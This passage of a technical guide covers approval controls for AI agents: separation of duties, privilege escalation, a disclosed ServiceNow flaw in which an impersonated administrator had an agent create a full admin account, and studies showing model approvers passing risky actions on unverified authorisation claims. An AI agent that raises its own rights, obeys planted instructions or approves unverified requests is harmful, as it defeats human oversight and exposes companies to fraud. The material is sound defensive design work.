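|---|---|---|
| Groups, including inherited ones | Support | Support, Quarter-End Helpers, Finance Leads |
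| View invoices | Yes | Yes |
| Request refunds | Yes | Yes |
| Approve refunds | No | Yes |

Dana gains one ordinary-looking permission that every reviewer has. It is a problem only because she can already request refunds. The gate can detect the conflict only by checking the permissions she would have after the change against a list of combinations that no one may hold. The order in which she gains the permissions doesn't affect this check, so the result would have been the same if Dana had started as a reviewer and the agent had proposed letting her request refunds, although that change would have looked even more harmless.

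An opinion piece from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, has a similar list for an agent that handles payments. The agent may prepare a wire transfer, but it should not create vendors, change bank account numbers, approve payments or release funds. Microsoft recommends tools that analyse combined permissions, because several roles that are reasonable on their own can together allow a harmful chain of actions.

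Stopping people from approving their own requests, as Stripe's system does, helps but doesn't make Dana's new role safe, because the rule only compares names. If Dana directs an agent that proposes refunds, the request carries the agent's name and the approval carries hers, so she has controlled both steps. Two employees who each hold both permissions can also approve each other's requests. Forbidding anyone to hold both permissions prevents the first problem and makes the second harder, though a company with three employees may not have enough people to do it. Such a company can allow the combination if it treats an agent's requests as coming from whoever directs the agent. In Dana's case, a simpler solution is to take away her permission to request refunds for as long as she helps with approving them.

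Two role changes can also create a conflict that neither creates alone. If one proposal lets a new employee request refunds and another lets him approve them, each passes when the gate checks it only against his current permissions. The gate should process changes to the same person's roles one at a time and include those still awaiting approval in each check, much as it reserves credits before the executor issues them.

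### Who may grant what

No agent may raise its own rights or those of its operator, meaning the person or team that runs or directs it. Every other limit on an agent depends on its permissions, so if an agent could extend them, a single planted instruction could lead it to remove all its limits. The gate should refuse these changes outright. If the agent needs a new permission, the people responsible for it can request one through a procedure the agent cannot use. To enforce the rule, the gate has to check whether each proposed change would raise the rights of the agent or its operator, including changes to groups they belong to. The agent also needs its own identity, because if it already works with an administrator's full rights, no change can raise them and the gate would never find anything to refuse. ISACA's piece likewise advises that agents should never inherit human permissions.

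The owner of the resource should approve access to it. Dana's manager knows whether she has time to help the finance team, but the head of finance knows what a refund reviewer can do and is responsible for the money. The owner may be hard to identify when access comes through a group. The person who manages Quarter-End Helpers may not know that its members also gain the permissions of Finance Leads, so the request has to go to the owner of those permissions, and the group's manager can't approve it alone.

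Extra access should end automatically. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice, and recommends giving an agent minimal permissions and briefly adding others for particular tasks. The identity system has to enforce the expiry, because an agent may not keep track of it. Access can continue after the role ends. If Dana logs in during a one-hour elevation and her session lasts eight hours, some systems will keep her elevated permissions active until the session ends. Accounts and access keys she created during the hour will also outlast it, so somebody should review them.

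The gate should also refuse any change that would remove the last administrator, because nobody at the customer's company could then repair the mistake. It should count only administrators who can still log in and whose role doesn't expire. Otherwise it could allow the removal of a permanent administrator because a temporary one remains, and the account would have none once the temporary role expired. If two administrators each ask to remove the other at the same moment, the gate has to finish the first removal before it checks the second. A company can still replace its only administrator by adding the new one first.

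Changes to approvers or approval rules need the strictest approval. Raising the review threshold for refunds from $333 to $5,000 removes the reviewer from almost every later refund, even though the change itself moves no money. Approval should be at least as strict as for the most sensitive change the rule protects, and it should come from people who were approvers before the proposal. Otherwise, new approvers could confirm their own appointment and bypass the existing rules. Tightening a rule needs the same approval as loosening it, because a stricter rule can also do damage, for instance by naming a reviewer who has left the company. Stripe's default rules for agents do not cover changes to approvers or approval rules.

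### The customer who wants to be administrator

The customer who wrote about the $310 refund also asked for her former colleague's administrator role. She talks to the vendor's agent but does not run it, so the ban on raising an operator's rights doesn't apply to her. The permissions she would gain all concern her company's account, so her company, as the owner, should approve them. A support employee at the vendor can check whether the company has agreed, but has no authority to choose its administrator.

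The case is simplest when the account has another administrator. The agent can then tell the customer that it has forwarded her request. The gate sends the request to that administrator through the contact details on file, so the vendor does not need to judge her story.

If the former colleague was the only administrator, the vendor has to establish that she has left and that the company wants this customer to succeed her. It can first write to her address on file. If she replies that she still works there, the customer's story is false. Silence proves little, since she might be on holiday. The vendor can then contact the person the company named for billing, using a phone number or address that was on the account well before the request. It should check when those details last changed, because a thief may have replaced them a week before making the request. Obtaining the approval includes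 verifying the billing contact's identity when she answers.

When a company has no usable contact left, the vendor can ask the customer to prove that the company controls its internet domain, for example by having someone add a code to the domain's public settings. Only a person who manages the domain can do this, but it doesn't show that the company chose this customer. The vendor should therefore also ask for written confirmation from a director it can find in a public company register and contact independently.

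Before the role takes effect, the vendor should notify every contact on the account and wait, perhaps for three days, so that anyone can object. An honest customer waits three days for the role, but the refund and the plan change can go ahead separately in the meantime. If the request came from a thief, the company can stop it as long as someone there reads the notice. The new role should not expire in this case, since that would leave the account without an administrator again.

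### The ServiceNow vulnerability

A flaw disclosed in January 2026 shows what can happen when an AI agent can create administrators. The flaw was in software from ServiceNow, which large companies use for internal services such as IT support and which includes AI agents. According to ServiceNow's description in *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), an entry in MITRE's public register of software flaws, an outsider could impersonate a user without logging in and do whatever that user was entitled to do. The entry rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10.

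In AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability*, Aaron Costello, who found the flaw, describes how he impersonated an administrator and used one of ServiceNow's agents to create a new account with full administrator rights. His employer AppOmni, a security company, reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. A week later ServiceNow fixed it on most of the systems it hosts, replaced the credentials involved and removed the agent. Customers who run the software themselves received updates to install. According to CyberScoop, ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix. AppOmni calls it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, but the company sells protection for ServiceNow's agents.

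The agent carried out a request that appeared to come from an administrator, so none of this required a malfunction. The register classifies the flaw as execution with unnecessary privileges, and TechInformed explains that such privileges make other weaknesses more harmful. ServiceNow had supplied the agent as an example with the product. It could create records of any kind, including user accounts and role assignments, which few companies probably needed from an example agent.

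The ban on raising an operator's rights might not have stopped the demonstration, because the new account nominally belonged to someone else and the impersonated administrator gained no permissions. Comparing the new account's permissions before and after the change would have sent the request to an approver, because a new account starts with none and every administrator permission counts as gained. That approver would have to be someone other than the administrator who seemed to be asking, and would have to answer in a way that an impersonator could not imitate.

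AppOmni also recommends requiring a second proof of identity when a chat channel links a person to an account, setting up an approval process for new agents, and removing agents that nobody uses. Unused agents are a risk because their permissions still work. Companies can start with the agents that ServiceNow's management tool identifies as inactive for more than 90 days.

### Most flagged customers are honest

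Suspensions raise a different problem, because the company often has to act on suspicion. Suppose 0.5% of its 100,000 accounts are fraudulent, and its detector flags 90% of those and 1% of the legitimate ones.

| | Accounts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| Honest | 99,500 | 995 | 98,505 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,445 | 98,555 |

Of the 1,445 flagged customers, 995 (about 69%) are honest. The detector flags only 1% of honest customers, but they outnumber fraudulent ones 199 to 1. An agent that suspended every flagged account would mostly lock out honest customers. On the $90 plan, those 995 customers pay $89,550 a month.

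Catching every fraudulent account would barely help, since 995 of the 1,495 flagged customers would still be honest. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would help much more, because the detector would then flag about 100 honest customers, and 82% of the flagged accounts would be fraudulent.

A second check can achieve something similar if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it also recognises 90% of fraud and wrongly flags 1% of honest customers. Applied to the 1,445 flagged accounts, it would leave 405 fraudulent accounts and about 10 honest ones flagged. But this calculation assumes that the two checks are independent. If the detector flagged a customer for logging in from another country, a second program that also looks at location will probably flag her again. A person who calls her and learns that she is travelling adds new information. Checking all 1,445 accounts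 at $4 each, the review cost in the refund example, would cost $5,780.

### A hold now, a suspension later

Waiting for a person to review a suspension also gives a fraudulent account time to do harm. It can charge stolen cards or send deceptive messages to other customers overnight, while the reviewers are asleep. Suppose each fraudulent account causes $200 of damage an hour, and each honest customer who loses access loses $20 an hour. If review takes six hours, suspending all the flagged accounts immediately prevents 450 × 6 × $200, or $540,000, of damage from the fraudulent ones. The honest customers lose 995 × 6 × $20, or $119,400. On these numbers, immediate suspension is worth it even though more than two thirds of the people affected are honest. It would not be worth it if an honest customer's hourly loss exceeded about 45% of the hourly damage from a fraudulent account.

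This is a strong argument for letting an agent act alone, but only briefly. Once a reviewer can tell the two groups apart, the company gains nothing by continuing to lock out the 995 honest customers. The agent should therefore be able to place an immediate hold, but a person should have to approve a lasting suspension.

A hold can be much narrower than a suspension. If the concern is stolen cards, the agent can block new payments but still let the customer read and download her records. If someone may have stolen her login, the agent should block downloads too, because a thief would want the records. The vendor should tell the customer about the hold immediately and give her a way to respond without logging in. This matters most for accounts with only one administrator, because nobody else on the account can contact the vendor from inside the software.

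The company also must make sure a hold is reversible in practice. An ordinary suspension may start a countdown to data deletion, cancel scheduled invoices or end the subscription, and a hold should do none of these. Even then, a hold can cause lasting harm to a shop on its busiest day of the year, so the company may want to review holds faster for customers who would lose the most.

A hold should end after a fixed time, perhaps 48 hours, unless a person extends it. Otherwise an unreviewed hold becomes a suspension that nobody approved. The agent must not be able to renew it on the same evidence. The limit works only with enough staff. At six minutes each, 1,445 reviews take about 145 hours, or two working days for nine people. If flags arrive faster than the staff can review them, the company should hire more reviewers or make the detector more selective, rather than let the holds run longer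 and make customers bear the delay.

### What European law requires

The legal rules for automated suspension depend on who loses the account and why. In the European Union, the main rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online services.

| Provision | Who must comply | What it requires | Main limits and exemptions |
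|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that decide about people using personal data | No solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | Allowed if necessary for a contract, authorised by law with safeguards, or based on explicit consent |
| DSA, Article 17 | Hosting services of any size, meaning services that store information for their users | A statement of reasons, at the latest when the restriction starts | Only if the reason is illegal content or content that breaks the terms; not for deceptive mass advertising, orders from authorities, or users whose contact details the service doesn't know |
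| DSA, Article 20(6) | Online platforms, meaning hosting services that also spread users' content to the public | Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which may not be solely automated | Same grounds as Article 17; most firms with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover or assets are exempt |

The DSA lets a platform suspend an account automatically, and Article 20(6) requires human involvement only once the user complains. Article 22 of the GDPR can require it earlier. Even where a contract or consent permits an automated decision, the user can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

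The vendor in the running case stores its customers' data, so it is probably a hosting service, but it isn't an online platform if it doesn't publish that data. If it suspends a customer for storing illegal files, it must give her a statement of reasons that includes the facts, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automated means and the ways to appeal. Article 17 also covers partial suspensions, so the vendor must give the statement when a hold on these grounds begins. The article probably doesn't cover a suspension over a stolen card, since the reason is the payment and not the customer's content. Article 22 protects people and not companies, so it matters most when the vendor locks out a sole trader or an individual user. Whether a short hold affects someone significantly depends on the circumstances, but two days without access may well be enough for a driver who earns a living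 through an app.

A case about Uber drivers also shows that a person's approval is not enough to make a suspension a human decision. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes how four drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts after Uber's systems flagged suspected fraud. For three of the four, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. A company that sends suspensions to an approver should therefore give that person the evidence, the customer's response and the power to lift the suspension.

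Under the EU's 2019 platform-to-business regulation, marketplaces that suspend business sellers must also give reasons, and in most cases 30 days' notice before ending the service altogether. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, wants to repeal parts of this regulation, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

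Article 22 may change. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees' interests in Brussels, describes the article as a general ban with exceptions and objects to the European Commission's plan to move away from that ban. Under the Commission's proposal, part of the Digital Omnibus package, automating a decision would no longer count as unnecessary just because a person could have made it. In a study for the European Trade Union Institute, reported by netzpolitik.org, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec conclude that this change would have strengthened Uber's position against the drivers.

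The member states seem less keen to change Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, found that an early Council draft appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* lists several changes to the GDPR but none to the rules on automated decisions, though its summary may be incomplete. As of 24 November, negotiations could not begin until the European Parliament adopted its position, according to Legal 500's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), so the existing Article 22 continues to apply.

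## Deciding who may propose, approve and execute

An approval protects a company only if the approver does not also control the request, so the company has to assign the duties before it designs the approval.

### Six duties and fourteen bans

A change proposed by an agent involves six duties, which the software vendor in the running example might assign like this.

| Duty | What the holder does | Example at the vendor |
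|---|---|---|
| Agent | Proposes changes through its tools | The support agent |
| Operator | Sets the agent's instructions and tools, or directs it in a particular case | The support software team, and any employee who gives the agent a task |
| Approver | Accepts or refuses a proposed change | A refund reviewer in finance |
| Executor | Holds the credentials and makes the change | A payment service that the billing team runs |
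| Rule administrator | Sets the limits and names the approvers | The security team |
| Log keeper | Stores the record and controls who can alter it | Internal audit |

Programs can perform some of these duties, but anyone who can log in to a program and change how it works also has that program's duty. If a refund reviewer knows the password to the server that runs the payment service, she is both approver and executor.

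Six duties form fifteen pairs. In fourteen of them, one person or program should never hold both duties.

| Never both | What the ban prevents |
|---|---|
| Agent and approver | The agent confirms its own mistake, or one planted instruction produces both the request and the approval. |
| Agent and executor | The agent pays without asking anyone, because it has the credential. |
| Agent and rule administrator | The agent raises its own limit. |
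| Operator and approver | An employee has the agent propose a refund to a friend and then approves it. |
| Operator and executor | An employee makes the payment directly, so no request ever reaches the gate. |
| Operator and rule administrator | An employee raises the review threshold to $5,000 and has the agent propose $4,900. |
| Approver and executor | A reviewer approves $310 and pays $3,100. |
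| Approver and rule administrator | A reviewer appoints an accomplice as the second reviewer. |
| Executor and rule administrator | Someone switches off a rule, makes a payment and switches the rule on again. |
| Log keeper and any of the other five | Someone makes an improper change and deletes the record of it. |

The remaining pair is agent and operator. The operator's job is to direct the agent, so the gate should treat them as one party.

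Most of these bans extend a long-standing accounting rule that whoever authorises a payment should neither hold the money nor keep the books. AC-5, the NIST control on separation of duties, leaves each organisation to name the duties it needs to separate and to set up access rights to match. Open Security Architecture notes that the current version also calls for the policy to span several systems. Checking each system separately can miss a conflict. For example, the billing system may list Dana, the support employee, as someone who requests refunds, while the identity system lists her as someone who names the reviewers.

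Pismo's *Dual approval* documents a trial feature of a banking platform that implements part of this division. Employees with an operator role can request an adjustment to a customer's balance, but only someone with a separate approver role can accept it. Requesters can cancel their own requests but not approve them, and Stripe also forbids self-approval. Approvers can approve a request with a click but must write a reason to reject one, so approving is slightly less work. A pending adjustment doesn't block further adjustments to the same account, so a company that wants a cumulative limit would have to reserve the amounts itself.

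### Static and dynamic separation

In role-based access control, people receive permissions through roles. The NIST model, which became an American national standard in 2004, includes two ways to separate duties.

Static separation restricts which combinations of roles a person may hold. Each rule consists of a set of roles and a number *n* of at least two, and nobody may hold *n* or more roles from the set. With the set "refund requester, refund reviewer" and *n* = 2, the identity system would have refused to add Dana to the group that made her a reviewer. If the set also includes the payment service administrator, a person may hold at most one of the three roles when *n* = 2 and at most two when *n* = 3.

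Dynamic separation lets a person hold both roles but restricts when she may use them. In the standard's formal definition, the restriction applies within a single login session, so Dana could request a refund in the morning, log out, and approve it in the afternoon. An approval system needs a stricter version that applies to each change. In a 1997 survey of the forms of separation of duty, Richard Simon and Mary Ellen Zurko described a version that lets a person act in both roles, but never on the same object. For each refund, the gate looks up everyone who took part and excludes them from approving it.

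Static separation is easier to check, because an auditor can do it from the list of roles alone, but it needs more people. A sensible compromise is static separation for the executor, the rule administrator and the log keeper, whose duties rarely need reassigning, and dynamic separation between operators and approvers if the team is small.

Another NIST control, AC-3(2), requires two people to approve commands or actions that the organisation selects. NIST calls this dual authorisation and suggests rotating the approvers to reduce the risk of collusion.

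### When two names are one party

A request and its approval can appear under two names in a log and still come from one party. They are separate only if no single cause, such as a dishonest employee, a stolen credential or a planted instruction, could produce both. An approval may protect against one of these causes but not another.

When Dana approves a refund that she told an agent to propose, she may catch a mistake, such as the agent entering $3,100 instead of $310. Her approval doesn't protect against her own dishonesty, so somebody else should approve any refund that the company wouldn't let her pay alone. If a customer started the conversation and Dana neither directed the agent nor can edit its instructions, she counts fully as a second party.

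Two agents that share a credential are one party, even if one proposes refunds and the other reviews them. The gate receives the same identity for both roles, and anyone who steals the credential can do both jobs. Microsoft warns that shared secrets erase accountability and make access slow to withdraw, and recommends giving each agent its own identity and a named human owner. Separate credentials are not enough if both agents have the same owner, who can have one propose a refund and the other approve it. The gate should compare the owners as well as the identities.

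In a one-person company, the owner both directs the agent and approves its requests. Her approval is still useful because she can catch the agent's mistakes and instructions that strangers plant in its input. Nobody inside the company can check her for fraud, but the money is usually her own. If she has investors or a lender, an outside accountant can compare the refunds with records obtained directly from the bank, although he will only find a problem after the payment. A thief who takes over her computer could both direct the agent and approve its requests, which is a reason to require approval on a separate device.

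If no approver is available in an emergency, only one party controls the change. Most changes can wait for an approver. Refunds are rarely urgent, and a short hold on a suspicious account needs no approval. For the few urgent changes that do need approval, such as restoring a customer's only administrator on the night before payroll, the company can let one on-call employee act alone, with a low cap and access that expires within hours. The system should alert other employees immediately, and one of them should review the change on the next working day. The change counts as unapproved until then, because the review can detect fraud but not prevent it. The agent must never be able to declare an emergency, because anyone can send it a message describing one. NIST warns against requiring two people where a delay would endanger public or environmental safety, but delaying a billing change seldom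 does.

### What a second reviewer adds

Once the parties are separate, a company can ask how much a second reviewer is worth. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 25% of bad requests. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same request 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%, of the time. In practice their mistakes overlap, because they find the same requests difficult and read the same screen. Let *m* be the share that each reviewer misses, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both always miss the same requests. Then

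share that both miss = *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

The first term is the probability that both reviewers miss if they are independent, and the second is the increase from their overlap. At a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both miss is 0.0625 + 0.5 × 0.1875, or about 16%.

The second reviewer catches *m* minus this share, or *m*(1 − *m*)(1 − *ρ*). At $4 per review and with 2% of requests wrong, as in the refund example, this gives the smallest change that justifies a second review.

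| Correlation | Both miss | Extra bad requests caught, per 100 | Smallest change worth a second review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 19 | $1,067 |
| 0.25 | 11% | 14 | $1,422 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 9 | $2,133 |
| 0.75 | 20% | 5 | $4,267 |
| 1 | 25% | 0 | None |

The $3,720 plan change justifies a second reviewer at a correlation of 0.5 but not at 0.75. Reducing the correlation may therefore be cheaper than hiring a third reviewer. One reviewer could check the invoices while the other contacts the customer, and neither should see the other's answer before giving their own.

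### Experiments with a second person

The formula assumes that people review as carefully in pairs as they do alone. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested this in two experiments on a task similar to approving an agent's requests. Participants cross-checked an automated system while doing other work, either alone or with a partner. Those with a partner who expected only a team result made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures, an effect psychologists call social loafing. Their combined performance was no better than one person's alone.

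A reviewer who normally catches 75% of bad requests would catch about 56% if she slackened to the same degree. Two such reviewers would miss 19% even if their mistakes were independent. If their mistakes had a correlation of 0.24, the two would do no better than one careful reviewer. In the experiments, participants who expected feedback on their own performance worked about as well as people on their own, and pairs then had an advantage over individuals. A company can create the same expectation by recording each reviewer's decisions separately and telling her which bad requests she missed.

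Most of the evidence on second checkers comes from hospitals, where two nurses often verify a medicine before giving it to a patient. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised trial published in March 2026, tested 82 nurses from two children's hospitals in simulated shifts with deliberate medication errors. A single nurse caught 66.3% of the errors, and two who checked separately caught 77.7%. If their mistakes had been independent, the pairs would have caught about 89%. The formula gives a correlation of 0.49 for these rates, although loafing accounts for part of that figure.

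The average combines very different results for experienced and less experienced nurses. Among nurses with at least five years' experience, the second check raised error detection from 63.2% to 82.5%. Among less experienced nurses, detection fell from 73.0% to 67.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. The less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they went first and knew that a colleague would check after them. The second check also added about five minutes for each set of medicines. In an earlier simulation trial, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), two nurses identified more errors than one.

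On hospital wards, the second check is often not independent. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021) reports observations of nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses, but the second nurse worked independently in only 36 cases. In more than nine out of ten, the first nurse had already shared information that could influence the second. Required double checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. When nurses double-checked without being required to, the odds of an error were 29% lower. They may have chosen well when to double-check, or they may take a check more seriously when they volunteer for it. Because the study was observational, its results cannot separate these explanations.

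*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review of 13 studies, found insufficient evidence that two checkers do better than one. In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skip the second check because of interruptions, time pressure, a lack of available colleagues and a belief that the risk is low. They recommend reserving double checks for higher-risk situations and providing the staff to do them. These findings are a reason not to require two approvals for every refund. If a rule requires more second reviews than people have time for, they will sign off without reviewing, and those approvals will look the same in the log as real reviews.

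Separation of duties is supposed to stop fraud as well as honest mistakes. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested whether two-person control, often called the four-eyes principle in Europe, reduces bribery. In his game, a client could send money to an official, who could keep it and return a favour that cost the public more than the two of them gained. Some officials decided alone and others in pairs. Pairs who disagreed could exchange messages for a minute, and if they still disagreed, the computer chose the honest option. The 192 participants played ten rounds with the same partners.

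When a second official could veto the decision, successful bribery rose from 25% to 42% if the pair shared the bribe and to 47% if each received the full amount. Had the two officials decided independently, the veto should have reduced it to about 6%. Judging by their messages, the officials seem to have helped each other see how cooperating with the client would pay off over ten rounds, which crowded out their concern for the public.

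The result is a warning about a set-up in which both officials profited from the bribe, could talk before deciding, stayed together for all ten rounds, and could not be caught. A refund reviewer normally gains nothing from a false refund. But the experiment supports rotating reviewers, as NIST suggests, and preventing them from discussing a request until each has answered. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put the second person on the briber's side. Adding that person made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated, so the adverse result doesn't hold for every form of the rule.

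### Whether a second model can be the second party

Companies have good reasons to want a language model as the approver. It answers within seconds at any hour, costs far less than $4 a review, and doesn't get tired or leave the work to a colleague. Whether it counts as a second party depends on the correlation discussed earlier, which researchers have measured for language models.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers answer questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. For a panel of *k* models with average correlation *ρ*, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

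*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

For this panel it comes to 2.18, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member did clearly better than the panel.

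Newer and better models make fewer errors, but more of those errors are shared. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 cases. The models were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. If two models each miss 8% of bad requests and their errors have this correlation, about 4.8% of bad requests will get past both, compared with 0.6% if the errors were independent.

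A second model from another company can still make the same mistakes as the first. Leading models from different providers were about as correlated with each other as three Gemini models were. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had published any connection between the two models. It also found that more accurate models are more correlated.

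Pairing a strong model with a weak one works better than pairing models of different brands. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. The small models were right just 66% of the time, but on these averages, a strong and a small model would both be wrong in about 3.6% of cases, less often than two strong models. However, the small model would object to about a third of the strong model's correct decisions, and a person would have to sort those out. These figures come from judging sentences and answers, so the correlation for refund requests could be higher or lower.

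A shared weakness matters more when someone exploits it. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, asked eleven models to approve or refuse 40 risky actions, such as a $480 refund or dashboard access for a contractor. Each action would be acceptable if somebody had really authorised it. Some requests came with a claim of authorisation marked "UNVERIFIED". In others, Hu removed the mark and the name of the agent making the claim. These are the approval rates for six of the models.

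| Model | No claim | Claim marked as unverified | Same claim without the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The first four models followed the warning when it was present but approved most requests when it was missing. The last two approved nearly everything that came with a claim of authorisation, whether or not it was verified. The warning can be lost by accident. When Hu passed requests through ordinary programs that summarise text and compress it for an agent's memory, the compression step alone lost the warning's meaning in 36% to 90% of cases. After both steps, three models approved 57% to 81% of the risky actions. Telling the models to accept only verified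 authorisation fixed the problem for two of them, made it worse for a third, and led a fourth to refuse many legitimate requests. Most of these models are small or old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how current ones behave. But the same thing could happen with the customer who wants the administrator role, if "she says she has her director's permission" reaches the approver as "has her director's permission". The gate should therefore keep the result of any verification in a separate field that no model can rewrite.

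Together, the measurements support using a second model as an additional filter, but not as the second party. It can block a change or send it to a person, but it should never release a change that would otherwise need a person's approval. With that limit, the errors it shares with the agent leave the company no worse off than it would be without the second model. Like the gate, the model should use data from the billing system, not the agent's summary. Ordinary code is still the better check where a fixed rule is enough.

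### What financial-control rules require

Companies listed in the United States also have a legal reason to control who approves payments. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires management to assess every year whether the company's internal control over financial reporting is effective. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion, following AS 2201, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

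Under AS 2201, internal control includes reasonable assurance that the company spends money only as its management and directors have authorised. The auditor has to judge whether a control would prevent or detect significant errors and fraud if people with the necessary authority and competence operate it as intended. The standard doesn't prohibit any particular combination of duties. A small company may have too few employees to separate them all, in which case the auditor must evaluate what the company does instead. Similarly, under the 2013 framework from COSO, a joint committee of American accounting organisations, management should separate incompatible duties and find alternatives where that isn't practical.

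A $310 refund is too small to affect a listed company's accounts, but an agent that issues thousands of refunds can significantly reduce reported revenue. The auditor therefore focuses on the controls that apply to all refunds, such as the review threshold, the cumulative limits and the rule about who may change them.

The rules don't settle whether a language model can be an approver, though their wording about authority and competence assumes a person. A company could argue that its model is an automated control, like a program that blocks duplicate invoices. AS 2201 lets an auditor rely on an earlier year's test of a fully automated control if nobody has changed the program and the company controls program changes well. A fixed refund limit can meet these conditions for years, but a model may stop meeting them within a month because its provider can update it. Even an unchanged model can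 answer differently when someone rewords the request.

The rules also don't specify whether two agents with the same operator count as separate, or whose authorisation an agent's request represents. For significant changes, a company can avoid both questions by naming an employee as the approver and giving them the authority to refuse.

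## Obtaining an approval the agent cannot produce

Naming an employee as the approver helps only if the approval comes from that employee and covers the change that the executor makes. The agent must therefore be unable to produce the approval, even while following a planted instruction, and the approval must name the exact change. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, use these two conditions to test whether an approval counts as a second factor, meaning a proof that someone who controls the first one doesn't also have. They stress that the proofs' independence matters more than their number. For example, a second password adds no protection if it is in the same stolen notebook as the first.

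### Why a "yes" in the chat is not enough

Suppose the support agent asks the customer whether it should go ahead, she types "yes", and the agent tells the gate that she agreed. The gate cannot verify this, because the agent could have sent the same message if she had typed nothing. Someone else using the chat could also have answered, including a thief with her login. Kodathala and colleagues recount a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which researchers tried to make agents fail. An agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who did not own the agent.

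Her "yes" also doesn't specify an amount, account or role. She agreed to what she understood the question to mean, but the tool call may differ. If she had a $310 refund in mind and the agent proposes $3,100, her "yes" seems to cover that too.

Some common improvements meet only one of the conditions. The agent can't press an approval button on the approver's phone, but if the agent wrote the text above the button, the approver is agreeing to a description and not to the change itself. A six-digit code sent to the phone also starts outside the chat, but if the approver types it into the chat, the agent has a code that would work equally well for a different change. The gate therefore has to write the request itself, receive the answer directly and link that answer to one change.

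Developers can't assume that their agent framework does this. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten frameworks. For eight of them, they could measure whether the change that ran could differ from the one the approver had accepted, and in four it could. None of the ten appeared to produce an approval record that an outsider could verify. A company can close several of these gaps with its own code.

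### One step-up from pause to release

The customer's request for the administrator role shows how a sound approval works. Suppose her company has another administrator, Martin, who registered a passkey with the vendor months ago. A passkey is a pair of linked keys. Martin's phone holds the private key, which makes signatures, and the vendor keeps the public key, which can only check them. The vendor must strictly control registration, because whoever registers an approver's first passkey can approve changes in that person's name. In the design Kodathala and colleagues built, registration requires a one-time invitation that doesn't pass through the agent.

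1. The gate stores the proposed change, with the account, the user and the new role, and pauses it. The agent receives only a reference number and can tell the customer that her request is waiting.
2. The gate computes a digest of the stored change, a short fingerprint that any alteration of the data would alter. It combines the digest with the reference number and a random number that it uses only once. This combination is the challenge.
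3. The gate notifies Martin through the contact details on file. He opens the vendor's approval page on his phone, and neither the notice nor the page passes through the agent.
4. The page shows a trusted display, which is an approval request that the gate writes from the stored change. It names the customer and her company and lists the permissions she would gain.
5. Martin approves and unlocks his passkey with a fingerprint or a PIN. His phone signs the challenge.
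6. The gate checks the signature with his public key. It also checks that the challenge belongs to this request, that the request hasn't expired, that nobody has used the approval before, and that Martin is still an administrator.
7. The executor makes the stored change. If the agent submits the request again with a different user or role, the digests don't match and nothing happens.

If Martin refuses or doesn't answer in time, the customer keeps her old role. The agent never handles anything it could present as his approval, so a planted instruction can at most cause an unwanted request to reach his phone.

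### What a passkey does not display

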